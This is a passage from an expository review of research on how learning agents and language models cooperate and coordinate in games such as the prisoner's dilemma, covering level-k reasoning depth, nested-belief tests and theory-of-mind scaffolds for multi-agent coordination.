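COLA did better in other games. In the Ultimatum game, one player either splits $10 equally or proposes to keep $8, and the other can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. At a high rate, COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the equal split, while at low rates every method reached the unequal one.

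The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the clearest evidence that consistency and cooperation are separate. At an assumed learning rate of 0.03, fourth-order agents were almost perfectly consistent, with an error below one ten-millionth, but they defected. At a rate of 1, COLA's agents were far from consistent, with an error of about 1, yet they came close to the best total payoff by playing a noisy version of tit for tat. The assumed learning rate mattered more than the accuracy of the agents' assumptions about each other, as in the simplified game above. COLA also needs access to the partner's payoffs and parameters, and Willi and colleagues tested it only on small two-player games.

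### Cooperation without a model of learning

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation from agents that make no explicit assumption about how their partner learns. The agents were small neural networks that chose each move based on the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each payoff was 2 higher than in Foerster and colleagues' version, so agents received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

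Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It was not told which kind of partner it had. The researchers tried a standard learning algorithm, which treats the partner as part of the environment, and a new one, which predicts both players' moves and the rewards and simulates 15 rounds ahead. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

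The agents defected when they trained without the fixed strategies. They also defected when they trained with the fixed strategies but were told at the start of each game what kind of partner they faced, so more information about the partner led to less cooperation.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, which is easiest to see with the reciprocal agent described earlier. If it cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects, a partner that always cooperates gets 0.2 per round on the new scale. Always defecting would yield 0, so the partner does best to cooperate, while the extorting agent collects 1.4. Extortion works only on a partner that adapts. The researchers tested each stage of the explanation separately:

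1. They trained an agent against the random fixed strategies alone. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response, without any change to its parameters.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with the predictive algorithm and 1.25 with the standard one.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, first within games and then through changes to their parameters, and both became more cooperative.

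Agents in the mixed population stay adaptable because they also face fixed strategies, and this adaptability lets other learners extort them. An agent that knows it is facing another learner does not need to work out its partner's strategy during the game. Against learners, it can use a separate strategy that ignores what they do, so they cannot extort it.

The third stage was less reliable with the standard algorithm, and some pairs moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection. The researchers suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since they also adapt to what they read and train on varied data, but the experiments used only small networks in one game. The researchers also chose the varied mix of partners that produced cooperation.

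### Predicting oneself along with the world

The idealised agents of Meulemans and colleagues weigh hypotheses about whole universes, themselves included. Their predictions are reliable only if the true universe is among these hypotheses, a requirement known as a grain of truth. This requirement is hard to satisfy when the partner is also forming beliefs. Suppose each agent has a list of strategies its partner might use. The first agent's best response may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, and so perhaps its best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. The regress has moved from the agents' predictions to their lists of hypotheses, and it ends only at a fixed point, a list that already includes the agents who reason with it.

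An ideal agent that weighs every computable universe is not itself computable, so a universe with two such agents is not among those it weighs. Meulemans and colleagues therefore give their agents a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer could. This oracle, which other researchers had introduced in 2015, can determine whether a program will output 1 with a probability above a given number, even if the program consults the same oracle.

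For some programs, the oracle must answer at random to avoid a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and no contradiction arises.

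An agent with such an oracle doesn't have to simulate a partner that is simulating it, because the oracle's prediction already accounts for the partner's use of the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this infinite-order theory of mind. They also prove that an alternative called a "reflective universal inductor" can exist. This predictor averages over programs that may themselves use the predictor. It is closer to how neural networks make predictions, but it requires all agents to start with the same prior beliefs and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

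None of these agents could run on a real computer. The researchers expect practical approximations to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how much of the benefit those approximations would keep. All the agents must also share one oracle, which the researchers call a form of "precomputed consistency" because its answers determine in advance what the agents would otherwise have to work out about each other. Programs that simulate each other similarly need a shared list of random numbers to sustain some outcomes.

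Consistent prediction still doesn't determine what the agents do. In one of the researchers' examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that its partner is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that its partner's strategy is an independent draw from a known population. The agents begin by defecting, and because they are in fact identical, their moves always match. Each match is further evidence that they are copies. They start cooperating once each thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy, which happens when

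α > *m* / (1 + *m*)

where *m* is the share of strategies in the population that would have defected in every round so far. If α is 20%, they switch when *m* falls below 25%. If at least a quarter of the population always defects against a defector, that never happens, and the two identical agents defect forever. Both outcomes are consistent with accurate predictions, and the agents' prior beliefs determine which one occurs.

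In games where agents must also learn what rewards to expect, their beliefs can sustain almost any behaviour. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its usual strategy would be a sign that its universe has terrible rewards, so it never departs and never finds out that it is wrong.

### Copies and near-copies

These agents can cooperate in a single round because they treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's, as a cooperating agent does in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Evidential decision theory allows this reasoning. Causal decision theory rejects it, because a causal theorist can accept that an exact copy will do whatever she does and still argue that her choice doesn't cause the copy's.

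Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential decision theory for agents that are part of the world they predict. Causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside, which they think suits an agent that is separate from the system it is modelling. An agent whose partner runs similar code isn't separate, and it ignores useful evidence if it reasons as though it were. This argument supports using the evidence to predict the partner, but a causal theorist can do that too and still deny that the evidence is a reason to cooperate.

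Real agents are rarely exact copies. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022), each agent sees only one number measuring how much the two agents' policies differ. In the simplest model, each player chooses a threshold for her agent, which cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

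If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose the first player lowers hers by a small amount *d*. Her agent now defects with probability 2*d*, because its threshold has fallen and the measured difference has risen. The other agent's threshold is unchanged, so it defects with probability *d*, due to the larger difference alone. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by *G*, so the first player gains 2*d* from her agent's defections and loses *Gd* from the other agent's. If *G* is at least 2, she gains nothing overall, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

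This equilibrium doesn't depend on evidential reasoning, because lowering a threshold changes the number that the other agent sees. Neither agent has to predict the other's predictions. With a suitable measure of difference, a single number can provably sustain every outcome that is better for each player than her minimax payoff, as full access to source code can. But both players can also set thresholds of 0 or below, and then their agents always defect. Under certain conditions on the game and the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and treats the players equally, but this doesn't guarantee that players will reach it.

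Learning agents often didn't cooperate. When Oesterheld and colleagues had randomly initialised neural networks take turns improving their responses to each other, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. The networks reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random policies.

Language models may also cooperate when told that they are similar to the other player. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random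 at every score.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff. As the score rose, it increasingly included the argument that a similar player would reach the same decision, whereas GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its partner's choice as independent and defected because its own choice could not affect it. Kundu and colleagues model the evidential reasoning with a probability *b* that a partner would copy any change the agent makes. If *b* is 0, their equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, and if *b* is 1, the agents choose the best outcome in which all act alike. When cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, switching from defection to cooperation increases the agent's expected payoff if *b* is above one half.

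Players in larger groups need to be much more similar. Under the researchers' guarantee, each of *n* players can fall short of the best shared outcome by up to 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the game's payoff range. If *b* is 95%, the maximum shortfall is 5% for two players and 37% for ten. Similarity-based cooperation was also much harder for the models in a game with more than two players.

It is unclear how much the models treated the score as evidence. Three cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores based on random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading a partner's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated the partner as highly similar. They cooperated more consistently than they did with the researchers' measures of similarity, but an agent that overestimates similarity may cooperate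 with a partner that defects.

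## How many steps language models reason about other players

An agent may not need nested predictions to cooperate with a similar partner, but it may need to know how far its partner reasons if that partner reasons differently. For language models, this involves three separate abilities: carrying out a stated number of best-response steps, inferring from a partner's behaviour how many steps the partner takes, and choosing a suitable number when the prompt gives no information about the partner. A model can have one without the others, so a single figure for its "depth" can mislead.

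### Games that can reveal depth

The training data of language models probably includes descriptions of the games economists use to measure people's depth of reasoning. Articles on the two-thirds guessing game list the guess for each level, so a model can give the level-two answer, 22.2, without taking two steps of reasoning.

In many games, as in the joint attack, two different depths of reasoning lead to the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this happens in a negotiation game that earlier researchers used to test language models. Suppose two players each claim some of five books, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than five. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player claims the remaining two. A level-2 player expects a claim of two and therefore claims three, just like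 the level-0 player. An observer who sees a claim of three can't tell whether the player reasoned two steps or none.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore require the action of a level-*k* player, *a*ₖ, to be different at every level from 0 to *K*, the deepest level tested. In a game with finitely many actions, this distinct-action condition can hold only up to some maximum *K*, because an action must eventually repeat. They adapted three known games to meet the condition and designed a fourth.

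| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, …, 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid; the higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each 6 | 0, 1, 2, …, 10 |
| Demand game | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if both demands total 20 or less; otherwise the lower demand gets 80% and the higher gets nothing | 20, 19, …, 11, 9 |
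| Ring of five players | Choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and 3 for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

### Carrying out a stated number of steps

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B in two conditions. In the first, the prompt described an opponent at a level from 0 to 9, so the correct reply took 1 to 10 steps of best response. In the second, the prompt didn't mention levels, and the model had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves it could look up. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct actions in the first condition, then in the second with the least noisy of three sets of past moves.

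| Model | Money request | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10 | 83.5 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90 | 87.5 / 14 | 88 / 2.5 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91 / 18 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 87 / 55 |

When the prompt stated the level, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek were exactly right in 71% to 92.5% of trials, although Gemma became less reliable at nine and ten steps. Sonnet was exactly right only about half the time but was within one step in at least 91% of trials in every game. Beyond the fourth step, it usually stopped one step short.

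Zhang and Sarkar used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to extract the chain of actions from each model's written reasoning. Against a level-5 opponent in the money-request game, a correct chain is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60, and the reply is 58. They checked whether each number was a best response to the one before it and whether the chain had the right number of steps. Sonnet's errors came from chains with the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculated best responses.

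Sonnet may have misread the prompt. For tasks of up to four steps, the prompt described the opponent's reasoning in words. From the fifth step on, it gave the opponent's level as a number. If that was "Level 5", for example, the correct reply was a level-6 action. A model that took the stated level as its own would fall exactly one step short, and Sonnet began to fall short where the wording changed. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth. But in the money-request and ring games, Sonnet did much better when it saw past moves than when the prompt stated the level, which would be odd if it couldn't take enough steps.

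In three of the games, a model could also find the right action without computing a best response at every level. In the money-request game, for example, it could compute one best response and then subtract 2 as many times as the level required. This shortcut fails in the ring game, where a model that kept subtracting 3 would choose 8 at level 4 instead of the correct 18. It would be right at only three of the nine depths Zhang and Sarkar scored. Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek were right in 71% to 87% of ring trials, and Sonnet was within one step in 98%, so all four must have done more than repeat a constant step.

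### Inferring an opponent's level

When the models had to work from past moves, their accuracy was 80% to 90% in the money-request game but at most 2.5% in the demand game. At first sight, the models seem able to infer an opponent's level in some games but hardly at all in others.

The scoring rule probably explains much of this difference. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with some randomness, but marked an answer correct only if it was the best reply to the move the opponent would make without that randomness. In the demand game, that move is 19 for a level-1 opponent, so the answer marked correct is 18. But in the least noisy histories, this opponent demands 19 only 41% of the time and usually demands less. If the opponent keeps playing this way, a demand of 18 earns 5.9 on average and a demand of 15 earns 10.5, so a model that read the history perfectly and maximised its average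 payoff would be marked wrong.

The auction has a milder version of the same problem. The most profitable bid is usually one higher than the bid counted as correct, because it also beats some of the opponent's higher bids. Only 10% to 18% of the models' bids exactly matched the bid counted as correct, but 78% to 90% were within one step of it. In the money-request game, the noise matters most at the tenth step. The request counted as correct is 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 default. The opponent asks for 52 in about 76% of its past games, so asking for 50 earns 68.3 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from asking for 70.

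The models' written reasoning suggests that they often identified the opponent's level. With the least noisy histories, their stated predictions of the opponent's move closely followed the opponent's true level at most depths. With noisier histories, the predictions were less accurate, and the models' actions no longer matched them.

Zhang and Sarkar also found that each model was more accurate when its written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice. DeepSeek, for example, was right in 21% of these trials and 10% of the others. Such reasoning may not have caused the higher accuracy, since a clear history could make both more likely. The relationship also doesn't hold across models, since Sonnet reasoned this way in only 6% of trials and DeepSeek in 66%, but Sonnet was slightly more accurate overall.

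A repeated game avoids the scoring problem because researchers can count wins. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps, with 40 rounds against each. They replaced the names of the three moves with letters so the models couldn't rely on what they had read about the game. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human players. However, the people had only three seconds for each choice, while the model's prompt contained the history of moves.

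In a second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models played the employee against a program that reasoned two steps. When prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned more, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though it predicted worse than chance. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models harder to predict. A higher payoff against a two-step opponent is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred how many steps its opponent reasons.

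### Choosing a depth unprompted

In the usual guessing game, players know nothing about the others' levels of reasoning. Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave this game to six models, 100 times each. The table shows the paper's estimates of τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, for three versions of the game.

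| Model | Two-thirds of the average | Half the average | Four-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 |

These models are now old, but the gap between the versions of the game is informative. Every model except GPT-3.5 could calculate the right guess in all three versions when Lee and Kader supplied the other players' numbers. When the models had to choose their own depth of reasoning, they took the most steps with the famous multiplier of two-thirds and hardly any with four-thirds, where each step raises the guess towards an equilibrium of 100. Lee and Kader suggest that the models' training text mostly covered games in which the guesses go down. But people also find the four-thirds version hard, so unfamiliarity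 may not be the whole explanation.

A model's depth of reasoning varied between games, as it does in people. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 2.8 steps in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-person guessing games but only about one step in Arad and Rubinstein's money-request game, where human players reasoned more steps.

A guess based on more steps of reasoning is not always more suitable, although Lee and Kader treat more steps as better play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which more recent models guessed about 18 on average, while people guessed about 37. Against those people, as in Nagel's sessions, the best guess is about 25. The models' average guess would be closer to this than the people's, but still too low because it overestimates how far the others reason.

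Results for the newest models rarely separate how deeply a model reasons about other players from its general skill. *GENSTRAT* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it scores each model game by game, and a score for a whole game doesn't show how many steps of this reasoning the model used to choose its moves.

### Calculating a level or remembering it

A model that remembers the usual answer to a game should make mistakes when the payoffs change. Zhang and Sarkar cite two experiments in which this happened. Nie and colleagues replaced named games with randomly generated payoff tables, and performance fell sharply. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of familiar games, and the models kept playing the usual strategy even though the equilibrium had changed.

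Teo argues that language models retrieve a level of reasoning that training has tied to a type of game, and then keep to it. The evidence comes from one older family, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds guessing game, the largest model guessed 44.44 almost every time, even when Teo raised the temperature to make its output more random. This is the highest guess left after two rounds of ruling out hopeless guesses, whereas the level-2 guess is 22.2.

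The constant answer could come from recall or from making the same calculation each time. Teo's stronger evidence comes from a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing always costs the contributor money but benefits the group. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the experiment Teo used for comparison, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size.

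The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the prompt gave a high average for the other players. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an indefinite length than when it had a known end. But at four of the five temperatures, it contributed its usual amount in the last round, even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that the model recognised the type of game but didn't work backwards from its end.

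Free-riding in the last round requires no nested reasoning, though, since a player only has to see that keeping the tokens earns more. The model's failure to free-ride may reflect a tendency to cooperate rather than an inability to reason ahead. Teo also notes that more capable models in a larger benchmark did defect in the last round, so the finding may not extend beyond these small models.

In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction in GPT-5. Fifty agents see a price and each decides whether to join a project. An agent that joins pays the price and receives its private value, between 0 and 49, plus β for every participant. If β is 0.75 and the price is 37.5, an agent that values the project at 0 breaks even only if all 50 join. It therefore has to predict whether the others will join, while they make the same prediction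 about it.

The game has one equilibrium, a fixed point at which the agents' expectations about participation are correct on average. It depends on the current price but not on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues therefore showed the agents the same six prices in different orders. They reasoned that agents who work out the equilibrium should do equally well in any order, while agents who extrapolate from past trends should do worse when prices jump up and down.

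With β at 0.25 and steadily rising prices, three rounds of history cut the typical error in participation from 6.2 agents to 0.8. In a sequence of price jumps that Liu and colleagues call "converging", the error fell only from 15.9 to 7.3. With β at 0.75, where the others' choices mattered more, the error in the converging sequence fell less, from 18.7 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that history largely stops helping when there is no trend, and that the agents' behaviour looks more like extrapolation than recursive reasoning.

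Their other sequence of jumps, "diverging", doesn't fit this conclusion. With β at 0.25, history cut the error in that sequence from 17.2 to 3.3, a larger reduction than in either steady trend. The error without history also ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 across the four orders, although the order can't affect agents who see only the current price. Something besides the presence of a trend must have differed between the runs.

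Using history is also compatible with reasoning about others. Past rounds are irrelevant only if everyone plays the equilibrium, and GPT-5's agents didn't play it when they had no history. An agent that notices this should use past participation to correct its predictions, much as Nagel's players reasoned from the previous round's average. So this experiment can't rule out recursive reasoning in GPT-5. Zhang and Sarkar's ring results also show that some models can calculate best responses step by step when the prompt tells them how many steps to take. The evidence for recall is strongest when a model faces a famous game and has to choose its own depth of reasoning.

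### Questions about nested beliefs

Psychologists and AI researchers also measure depth by asking who believes what. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" The question involves four orders of belief. But if all four people watched someone move the cake, and saw each other watching, that one event is enough to answer the question. A public announcement also saves people from having to track each order separately.

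You and colleagues therefore define a question's effective order. They divide the question into parts (where Amy thinks the cake is, where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on) and find the latest event that settles each part. The effective order is the number of different events. Suppose Amy and Ben see the cake on the table, Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. The move settles where Amy thinks the cake is, and an earlier event settles where she thinks Ben thinks it is, so the effective order is two.

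Most questions in older tests have a lower effective order than their wording suggests. Of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, only 2.5% had an effective order of four, and 85% had a right answer that was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. A model could therefore score well without following the whole chain of beliefs.

You et al. wrote new stories in which every layer depends on a different event, and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro on them. When the models answered without extended reasoning, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 32.5%. With extended reasoning, the models' average at the fourth order was 60.5%. Twenty people who answered questions about three of the stories were right 6.7% of the time at the fourth order,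 but they could not reread the stories.

The answer format can affect accuracy as much as the depth of the question. When You et al. offered seven answer choices instead of asking for a free response, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 34% to 92%, GPT-6 Sol's barely changed, and DeepSeek's fell from 36% to 30%. A model may be able to eliminate wrong options without working out what each person believes.

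DeepSeek V4 Pro's results suggest that nested-belief questions and level-*k* games measure different abilities. When the prompt stated the opponent's level, the model chose the exact action in 86.5% to 91% of Zhang and Sarkar's trials, across tasks of up to ten steps. On fourth-order belief questions about stories, it was right 14.5% of the time when it answered directly, and 23% on a subset of the stories when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The games require a model to apply one rule repeatedly to the latest number, while the stories require it to find a different event for each layer of belief and keep track of who knew that someone else had seen it.

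This record-keeping seems to be the hard part. You and colleagues wrote a short program that answers nested questions from a list of events and who knew about each. With correct lists, it answered all 90 questions in one test set correctly. When the four models wrote the lists using extended reasoning and the program answered the questions, accuracy at the fourth order rose from 60.5% to 83.2%. An agent whose partners have each seen different messages may need such a list even if it never takes more than one step of best response.

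## Whether deeper modelling helps language-model agents coordinate

An agent can reason correctly at every step and still fail to coordinate if its partner takes a different number of steps than the agent assumed. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* by fixing the reasoning depth of language-model agents and pairing them in different combinations.

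The agents ran on LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. Depth here means the order of theory of mind (ToM), counted as in de Weerd and colleagues' experiments, starting from a ToM-0 agent that responds only to the situation in front of it. A program around the model, called a scaffold, had it generate the nested predictions and then choose an action, so the agents didn't choose their own order.

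### How the orders fit together

In the simplest task, two agents chose A or B in each of 15 rounds. Both received 5 points if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same, so the maximum was 75. In one version, each agent knew only what had happened in the previous round. Every game began as though both had just made the same choice.

Suppose that choice was A.

- A ToM-0 agent acts as though its partner will choose A again, so it switches to B.
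- A ToM-1 agent expects a ToM-0 partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- A ToM-2 agent expects a ToM-1 partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

Two agents that both switch move together from A to B and back, and two that both stay remain on A, so neither pair ever scores. If one switches and the other stays, they score immediately. After that, agents at every order of modelling repeat their last choice, so the pair scores in all 15 rounds.

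ToM-0 and ToM-2 agents therefore act alike in this game, and a ToM-3 agent would act like a ToM-1 agent. Mu and colleagues, who tested nothing above order 2, call two orders aligned when they differ by one. But if a ToM-3 agent acts like a ToM-1 agent, orders 0 and 3 would work just as well. A pair needs one odd and one even order, like level-*k* players in the Battle of the Sexes, so raising both orders by one doesn't help.

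The other tasks were two grid puzzles, in which agents had to reach their own targets without blocking each other, and a version of the cooking game Overcooked with a symmetrical kitchen. The table shows averages over 30 runs. Where the two players' orders differ, the averages include both ways of assigning the orders.

| Orders | A or B, last round only (points) | A or B, running counts (points) | First grid (steps, limit 30) | Second grid (steps, limit 30) | Cooking (steps, limit 100) |
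|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

Pairs that were one order apart did far better in every task than the badly matched pairs. In the A-or-B game, the badly matched pairs scored less than the 37.5 that two agents choosing by coin toss would average. A pair of orders 1 and 2 did no better than a pair of orders 0 and 1, and took slightly longer to cook.

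In the version with running counts, the agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option. Pairs that kept switching together built up nearly equal counts, which left the model with no clear reason to prefer either option. Its small random variations then sometimes led one agent to switch while the other did not.

### An agent that estimates its partner's order

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that doesn't know its partner's order in advance. It predicts its partner's next move three times, as if the partner were ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2, and tracks which predictions are right. They tried two rules for choosing among the predictions. "Follow the leader" uses the order with the fewest errors so far. "Hedge" makes a weighted random choice of order, and multiplies an order's weight by about 0.37 each time its prediction is wrong.

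With follow the leader, the adaptive agent scored 75 against ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 against ToM-1 partners. One would expect this 5-point gap if the agent starts by assuming its partner is ToM-0. Both it and a ToM-1 partner would then stay put in the first round, and the agent would correct itself in the second.

Two copies of this agent scored 0 because each keeps learning about a partner that changes in the same way at the same time. Both start by assuming order 0, so both stay. Each has now seen its partner stay, which fits order 1, so both switch. The switch counts as an error for order 1, which leaves all three orders with one error each, so both return to order 0 and stay again.

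Two Hedge agents averaged 68.2, because their random draws soon led one to stay and the other to switch. Working through the rule by hand gives an expected score of 68.6 for two Hedge agents, 69.9 for a Hedge agent with a ToM-1 partner and about 73.1 with a partner of either other order. The measured averages were within half a point of these figures. The language model therefore contributed little to this game beyond carrying out the scaffold's steps. Agents could also coordinate this well without modelling each other. Two agents that tossed coins until their choices differed, and then repeated those choices, would average 70.

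In the grid puzzles, a pair of follow-the-leader agents took 20.9 and 27.2 steps on average, while a pair of Hedge agents took 7.6 and 8.6. In the cooking game, both pairs took about 51 steps, perhaps because a more complicated task gives identical agents more chances to diverge.

In the cooking game, Mu and colleagues also tested agents that have no explicit model of a partner. In pairings of different agent types, the adaptive agents averaged 48 to 49 steps, and agents with a fixed order averaged 56 to 65. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 49, although the adaptive agents mostly classified it as ToM-0.

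### Looser tasks and fixed orders

The advantage of well-matched orders shrank when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's output more random. Agents still had to choose differently, but whichever option an agent expected its partner to choose, two others would differ from it, and random choices would score 50 on average. When agents knew only the last round, pairs with orders 0 and 1 still did best, with about 74 points. Pairs with orders 1 and 2 averaged 54, no more than two ToM-1 agents and less than the badly matched orders 0 and 2, which averaged 65. Because Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, their results can't show which mattered more.

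Earlier experiments with higher orders had given mixed results. Mu and colleagues cite several in which a higher order didn't improve performance, which researchers blamed on either the models' limited ability or too much reasoning. Poorly matched orders could also explain these results. *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) had already proposed choosing partners by how well each agent's beliefs about another fit the other's actual behaviour. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* reports that theory-of-mind prompts moved groups of agents from disordered behaviour towards stable behaviour aligned with a shared goal.

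Mu and colleagues' scaffold held each agent to a set way of reasoning. Their experiments show what happens when agents reason to given depths, but not which depth a model would choose for itself, or whether it would reason in levels at all. Without the scaffold, a model might choose at random. The agents also couldn't talk. If one could announce "I'll take A", the A-or-B game would be easy at any depth.

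### Copies with a shared plan

In many tasks, agents that run on the same model face the same problem as the two follow-the-leader copies. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (*Theory of Scene*, 2026) studied pairs of agents built on Qwen3.5-35B that saw the same scene and differed only in a label, Leader or Follower. Each pair had ten steps to take eight targets without exchanging messages. In some episodes, an agent could take a target only if its partner chose a different one. In others, the agents could take a target only if both chose it in the same step.

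If two agents independently choose from eight targets using the same probability distribution, the chance that they pick the same one is at least 1/8. Their chance of taking all eight in the minimum of four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Predicting each other doesn't raise this limit if both predict in the same way from the same information.

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary theory-of-mind prompts with their own method. In their method, each agent uses the scene to decide whether a target requires the agents to separate or meet, then takes the role that fits its label.

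| Share of episodes completed | Must separate | Must meet | Both kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction of the partner | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predicts the partner | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Predicts the partner and reads roles and task | 89% | 69% | 79% |
| Reads roles and task, no prediction | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Prediction helped agents separate but made it harder for them to meet. When agents had to meet, which they could do well without predicting, they predicted their partner's target more than 90% of the time. When they had to separate, they predicted it only about 30% of the time. Even with the same information about roles and tasks, agents did worse when they had to act on a prediction.

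However, the successful method relies on a shared convention as well as a careful look at the scene. Its prompt tells every agent to put the targets in a standard order before dividing them. The result is therefore good evidence that a shared plan can replace mutual prediction, but weaker evidence that agents from separate developers would arrive at the same plan.

### Models without a set order

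In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models that could reason without restriction about unfamiliar partners. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong, and he can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. Alice can turn on a light as a signal, which doesn't change the payoff, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the payoff by 5. Removing the wall therefore guarantees 5. The two have never agreed what the light means, and if Bob is going to guess, signalling does better than removing the wall only if he has more than a 75% chance of reading the light correctly.

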